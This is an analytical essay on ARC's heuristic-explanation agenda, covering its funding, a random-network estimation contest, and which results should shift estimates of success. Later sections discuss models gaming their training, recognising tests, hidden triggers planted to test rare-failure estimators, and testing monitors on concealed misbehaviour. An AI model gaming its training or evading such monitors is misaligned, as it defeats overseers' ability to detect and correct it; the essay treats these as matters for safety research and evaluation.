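ARC's contest opened in May 2026 with a prize fund of $100,000, which rose to $150,000 in June. AIcrowd divides the fund into $120,000 for the best scores and $30,000 for the best algorithmic contributions, with small extra awards for helpful feedback. Since any method can win a score prize, only the $30,000 is reserved for the kind of new ideas ARC is looking for.

| Funder | When | How much | For what | Kind of work |
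|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 | General support for ARC | Proof-grade, with ARC's other work |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2022 | $16.6 million | Alignment projects using deep learning | Interpretability in general, among other subjects |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1.25 million over two years | General support for ARC | Proof-grade, with ARC's other work |
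| Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | About $40 million planned | Technical safety research | All three kinds, among other subjects |
| AISI and partners | July 2025 to 2026 | £27 million for the first round | Alignment research | Interpretability and estimation of rare failures, among other subjects |
| ARC's contest | May to October 2026 | $150,000 in prizes | Estimating the outputs of random networks | Proof-grade in aim, but open to any method |

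The contest is the only entry since 2024 that is entirely about a proof-grade problem. It is also the smallest in the table, and its prize fund is smaller than an average grant from the Alignment Project. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams, so its rows don't add up to the field's budget.

### Measures of attention

The shallow review estimates that the equivalent of 1–10 full-time people work on heuristic explanations. This is consistent with ARC's own list, but the range is too wide to show a trend, since growth from four people to eight would not change the estimate.

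Judging by citations, few researchers seem to have taken up compact proofs. In September 2026, the 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues had 14 citations, according to MATS, a research training programme where one of them was a fellow. That is few after two years in a field of hundreds of researchers. But citation counts differ between databases, a passing mention counts as much as a criticism or a major extension, and some citations may come from the same authors. Gross was involved in both of the follow-ups that did the most to develop the method, on group operations and clock arithmetic.

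The contest produced much larger numbers, which are harder to interpret. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who examined 1,405 graded submissions. AIcrowd allowed each team 50 submissions a day, so a single team could have made that many in just over four weeks. The public leaderboard had at least 147 entries when Phase 1 ended, which is probably a better guide to how many teams took part. Comparing submission counts between Phase 1 and Phase 2 would be misleading, because AIcrowd has cut the daily limit to 10.

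Some of this attention came from AI systems. One contestant, bgrubbs1984, wrote in reply to *A technique census of Phase 1* that an AI setup "did the bulk of the work". Submissions may increasingly reflect how much computing people can afford and how long they leave their agents running.

Many contestants seem to have treated the problem as a self-contained puzzle with a cash prize rather than as part of ARC's wider agenda. The forum had 53 topics before anyone published a write-up connecting the contest to ARC's paper on wide random networks, according to the August update of *A technique census of Phase 1*. But a few contestants worked hard, which a count of entries doesn't show. One write-up has a 115-page appendix, and another contestant submitted an 82-page report. Someone who spends weeks working out why cumulant propagation fails in deep networks may be more useful to ARC than a hundred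 casual entries.

The organisers also plan a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, provisionally on 11–12 December 2026. It should bring the problem to people outside AI safety, but it's unclear how many of them will work on it afterwards. The prize results, which might attract more attention, were originally due on 1 October, but one contestant now gives the date as 15 November.

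### How much the moves should count

Nanda's team spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks before it changed course, so its judgement deserves more weight than an onlooker's. But it changed course partly because the alternatives had improved. Nanda says models are now capable enough to show behaviour such as recognising a test, so researchers can study it directly, which was impossible a year earlier. A researcher could leave ambitious work for that reason without thinking it had become less likely to succeed.

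The people who remain in a small field are also a biased sample of opinion about it. Matolcsi left ARC because he thought its plan would fail, and Christiano came back because he thought it might succeed. A survey of ARC's current staff would therefore mostly reach people who find the plan promising enough to work on, and a poll of Nanda's team would likewise overrepresent people who prefer pragmatic work.

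Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues research like ARC's. The small number of people doing it (ARC has five researchers) is consistent with his view, but equally consistent with most researchers having considered the work and sensibly chosen something else. Someone deciding where to work should give some weight to what experienced researchers have chosen. Those choices reflect what they believe is the best use of their time, though, and the number of people working on ARC's conjectures doesn't affect whether the conjectures are true.

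## Which results would change the assessment

Informed people's estimates of ARC's chances differ by more than a factor of ten, and a handful of results could bring them closer together. A result should move a reader according to how much more likely it is if the research will eventually succeed than if it won't:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{result, if the research will succeed})}{\Pr(\text{result, if it won't})}.$$

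The results that would change the assessment most are failures at easy steps and successes at hard ones. Suppose an easy step has a 95% chance of working if ARC's plan is sound, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who gives the plan a 10% chance should raise that to about 13% if the step works, and lower it to about 2% if it fails. A hard result that is ten times as likely if the plan is sound as if it isn't would raise the same person's estimate from 10% to about 53%, and would raise an estimate of 1% to about 9%.

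This table lists the results that would raise the assessment, roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Result | Disputed claim it bears on | How far success should move a reader | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates keep beating sampling as random networks get deeper | Calculation can cope with noise | A little | Yes at 16 layers and width 1,024, by a contestant's account; no at 32 layers and width 256 |
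| Estimates beat sampling on random transformers | The methods aren't limited to simple networks | A little | ARC describes it as future work |
| An estimate matches sampling on AlgZoo's 432-weight network | Researchers can handle structure and noise together | Moderately | Not by ARC; one claim that nobody has verified |
| A program does the same for trained networks without human analysis | Explanations are affordable to find | A lot | Preliminary progress on two-layer networks |
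| An estimate predicts a rare failure, and a search confirms it | The work can reveal dangers that testing misses | A lot | Only for random networks, where rare events are easier to predict |
| A compact proof gives a useful bound on one behaviour of a real language model | Proofs can survive the noise in a large model | A lot | Gross had just started trying in early 2025 |
| The cost of explaining grows no faster than the cost of training | Explanations stay affordable at the frontier | The most | ARC has no automatic method whose cost it could measure |

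### Depth and transformers

ARC's method for random networks did badly on the 32-layer networks in Phase 1 of its contest. *Phase 1 write-up*, a contestant's report from August 2026, measured how the method loses its advantage as networks get deeper. Adding third-order cumulants to the means and covariances cut the error 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32. Fourth-order cumulants still helped where the contestant could compute them, but computing them at 32 layers would have needed 122 GB of memory.

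In Phase 2, where the networks are wider and shallower, the result reversed. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, September 2026) reports beating sampling by a factor of about 200 with a program that runs no samples. The comparison is fair to sampling because the contest multiplies a program's squared error by the share of the budget it uses, and halving a sampler's runs doubles its squared error, so its score stays the same. But the result is self-reported, and 504aldo fitted some of the program's constants to eight public networks.

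The result fits ARC's conjecture that the ratio of depth to width is what matters. It should change the assessment only a little, mostly by offsetting the discouraging Phase 1 results. Beating the best samplers at 32 layers and width 256 would change it more.

Large language models are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and about 12,000 activations per token. But each word a model writes is fed back in as input, so a calculation about a thousand-word answer would have to pass through far more than 96 layers. A method that works only in shallow networks might therefore predict a model's next word but not its behavior over a long conversation.

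Winer of ARC suggests asking an academic to extend the method from MLPs to transformers, which implies that he considers the extension fairly manageable. Attention adds a new difficulty because it multiplies activations by one another. Success on transformers with random weights would be mildly encouraging, but failure after a serious effort would be a much bigger setback, because ARC's approach to language models has to start with them.

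### Why random networks reveal little about trained ones

ARC's theorem about random networks bounds an estimator's average error over all random weights, but a trained network is very different from a typical random one. ARC's explanation of its ten-weight network contains about 40 bits of surprise, so only about one random network in a trillion would fit it. An estimator could be badly wrong about every such network with almost no effect on its average error over random networks.

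Random networks have no learned mechanism, so success on them is also almost no evidence that researchers can find explanations with a practical amount of resources. Christiano considers that the riskier claim.

Winer hopes that advice can describe a trained network as a typical draw from a much narrower distribution. For the ten-weight network, that might be the distribution of networks whose coefficients nearly match in the right places. If researchers could find such descriptions, methods for random networks could also work on trained ones.

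*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proposes harder test cases, such as random weights that aren't independent and weights an adversary has chosen. Progress on either would be more informative than another improvement on independent random weights.

### The 432-weight network, and how to pass the test with a trick

AlgZoo's 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, so running it on $N$ random sequences estimates its accuracy with an expected squared error of $0.953\times0.047/N$. To match sampling, a method that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs must come within about 0.2 percentage points, on average over noisy copies of the network. An explanation that is off by 10 percentage points does no better than running about five sequences. ARC suggests a better test that takes more computation, which averages over networks trained from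 different random seeds.

A reply on ARC's behalf in the comments on *Returning to ARC* says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

Someone could pass the test without learning how to explain larger networks. They could find a faster way to check the network's regions one at a time, but if the work doubled with each number in the sequence, going from 10 numbers to 30 would still multiply it by about a million. They could also run thousands of noisy copies in advance and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from the weights. The formula might beat sampling on new copies, but only because they had done the sampling beforehand.

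Contestants have already used tricks of this kind. According to *Phase 1 write-up*, programs fitted directly to the 50 public networks dominated the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard. marius_binner noticed an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Honest methods can also fail to carry over to larger networks or repeated layers. 504aldo rebuilt the analytic part of Team Puffi's Phase 1 entry for the larger Phase 2 networks, and the rebuilt version's error was more than 40 times that of 504aldo's own program. *Phase 1 write-up* describes a trained replacement for one step of the calculation. It was 40% more accurate over one layer, but its error grew by 12,000% when it was applied layer after layer.

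A good precaution is to finalize the program first, then run it unchanged on larger networks, other tasks and new seeds, while recording how fast its compute use grows. A success on the 432-weight network would count for much more if the program also passed this check.

### Trained networks without human help

An automatic method would observe a training run, produce the advice by itself, and match sampling on networks trained from new seeds. This is close to the first of the three abilities that make up ARC's "most ambitious goals", which Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving. The other two are handling models trained on real-world data and using its estimates to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

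A second-hand summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling* mentions preliminary progress on trained two-layer networks. A convincing result would need to cover deeper networks and several tasks, since a method could exploit something peculiar to two layers.

Game-playing networks would make a good intermediate test between AlgZoo and language models, because the rules define the inputs and the result exactly. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Its network is fairly small because the program also relies on a search algorithm. An estimator would succeed if it could predict how often KataGo beats another program, using less computation than playing the games. Someone replying on ARC's behalf warned that explaining a chess network would probably be as hard as explaining a language model, apart from the simpler inputs.

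### Rare failures, proofs and costs

Suppose that before anyone has seen a trained model fail, an estimator predicts that it fails once in 100 million runs. Ten billion runs should produce about 100 failures, enough to check the prediction to within roughly 10%. That many runs is practical for a small network, since ARC used even more samples to measure its random networks.

The failure would have to come from a separate mechanism rather than be an extreme case of ordinary behaviour. A tester could arrange this by training a hidden trigger into some of the models and not telling the estimator's developers which ones. The developers should also publish every prediction, because an estimator that predicts hundreds of failures will get a few right by luck. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers, but the best method had to find inputs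 that caused the rare output.

For a compact proof about a language model to be useful, a reasonable target would be a guaranteed accuracy within a few percentage points of the accuracy found by sampling, on a behaviour people care about, in a model not designed to make proofs easy. Improving on brute force would not be enough. There are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs, so running the model on as many as is feasible guarantees an accuracy of practically zero. A proof that guaranteed 0.1% would far exceed this and still be worthless in practice.

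A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might find good explanations for many small regions of the data but no single explanation for all of it. The regional explanations would be enough for a proof if the regions together covered every input, since a prover can add up the bounds. They would be much less useful if the regions left gaps, because the worst behaviour might occur there.

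The most important result would be a measurement of how the compute needed to explain a network grows with the compute used to train it. Researchers would train networks of several sizes and explain each to the same standard. The range of sizes has to be large. If explanation compute grows as training compute to the power 1.1, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raises the ratio of explanation compute to training compute only 2.5-fold, which is easy to mistake for inefficient code. A power of 1.5 would be obvious, because the same increase would raise the ratio 100-fold. Between a network that takes $10^{10}$ operations to train and a frontier model that takes $10^{26}$, even a power of 1.1 would raise the ratio about 40-fold.

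### Results that would lower the assessment

Winer writes that continued failure to turn structure into advice on toy examples "will be a huge red flag". ARC has no clear success of this kind yet, so the warning sign is already partly there, though Winer doesn't say how long the failure would have to last. Continued failure should count heavily against the bet, because ARC can choose the easiest examples and every later step depends on being able to do this.

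A regularity with no short explanation would count against the claim that explanations exist, but nobody is likely to establish one cleanly. Winer, for example, estimates how many numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors by assuming that the answers for different numbers are independent, which nobody has proved. If the assumption is false, ARC expects that somebody could correct the estimate with a further argument. Any unexplained pattern may therefore be one that people haven't explained yet. Such cases count for more the longer capable people, or AI systems, have searched without success. By that standard, Matolcsi's example of Hadamard matrices already counts a little against ARC.

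The case for this bet would also weaken if better sampling beat white-box methods, which use the network's weights, whenever a network is deep or trained. Among the published Phase 1 methods, sampling did beat white-box methods at 32 layers, but two results in *A technique census of Phase 1* limit what we can conclude from that.

One contestant, kaileh57, proved that in an idealised model of very wide networks, no fixed list of up to 66,048 inputs can do more than about 0.02% better than the Kerdock set that several contestants used. Large further gains must come from elsewhere, such as more efficient computation or using the weights. Another contestant, trim_qewas, gave a program the true means and covariances at every layer and found that the program would have placed about fifth, ahead of every entry with a write-up, including those that used sampling. Contestants couldn't calculate the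 means and covariances accurately enough through 32 layers to achieve this.

All of this concerns random networks. If samplers also won a contest on small trained networks, that would be much stronger evidence against ARC's approach, because ARC hopes to exploit the structure that trained networks have.

### ARC's reasons to stop, and the next 6–12 months

ARC has said it would drop any method that scales worse than training, and that it might change direction if someone disproved its no-coincidence conjecture, though a disproof is unlikely soon. It hasn't set a threshold for ending the whole agenda. An outsider therefore has to decide in advance what would count as failure, because otherwise ARC could drop one method after another without the agenda ever failing.

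In August 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC is making a specific bet that it can prove wrong. If the bet fails, he sees "a significant probability" that ARC will find out within 6–12 months (February to August 2027). He didn't promise success by then or say which experiments would decide the question.

Taken literally, this means that a year without ARC announcing failure should slightly raise a reader's estimate. If ARC had a 40% chance of recognising within the year that a doomed plan was failing, a reader who started at 10% should go up to about 16%. But this relies on ARC being willing to recognise failure, and it ignores whether ARC has made visible progress. If a sound plan has a 60% chance of producing one of the harder results on trained networks within the year, and a doomed plan has a 20% chance, a year without such a result should cut the estimate from 10% to about 5%.

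Less than two months have passed, and the main public evidence comes from the contest, which can't settle a question about trained networks. AIcrowd gives 24 October as the deadline for Phase 2 write-ups on new algorithms, and 504aldo reports that the leading entries use less compute and are more accurate than any published technique can explain. If their methods are mechanistic, ARC's theory of random networks will have advanced quickly. The more important results to look for by August 2027 are a toy problem in which ARC fully understands how to produce advice, and an automatic method that works on at least some AlgZoo networks.

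### Results from other safety research

The bet is worth less if simpler methods keep working. In the comments on his post, Christiano says that ARC's methods would probably work even if highly capable models always learned to game their training. Other approaches, he says, depend on developers being able to prevent this without making the models much less capable.

Researchers could train increasingly capable models in several different ways, then check whether the models game their training in situations it didn't cover. The case for ARC's backup plan would be much weaker if inexpensive changes to training reliably prevented gaming even in far more capable models, and stronger if every version learned to game its training.

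A commenter argued that existing alignment methods make little difference, because recent hacking incidents happened at roughly similar rates across developers' models even though the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. That would be important evidence if it held up, but the commenter gave no figures, and the developers also differ in how they test their models and how closely they monitor them.

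Steering vectors and monitors also need testing on stronger models. A good test would hide known misbehaviour in each new generation of models and measure how much of it the existing methods catch. Partial understanding would look sufficient for longer if that share held steady. If it fell sharply, success by ARC would become more valuable but no more likely. ARC would also have less time to finish if developers kept deploying stronger models anyway.
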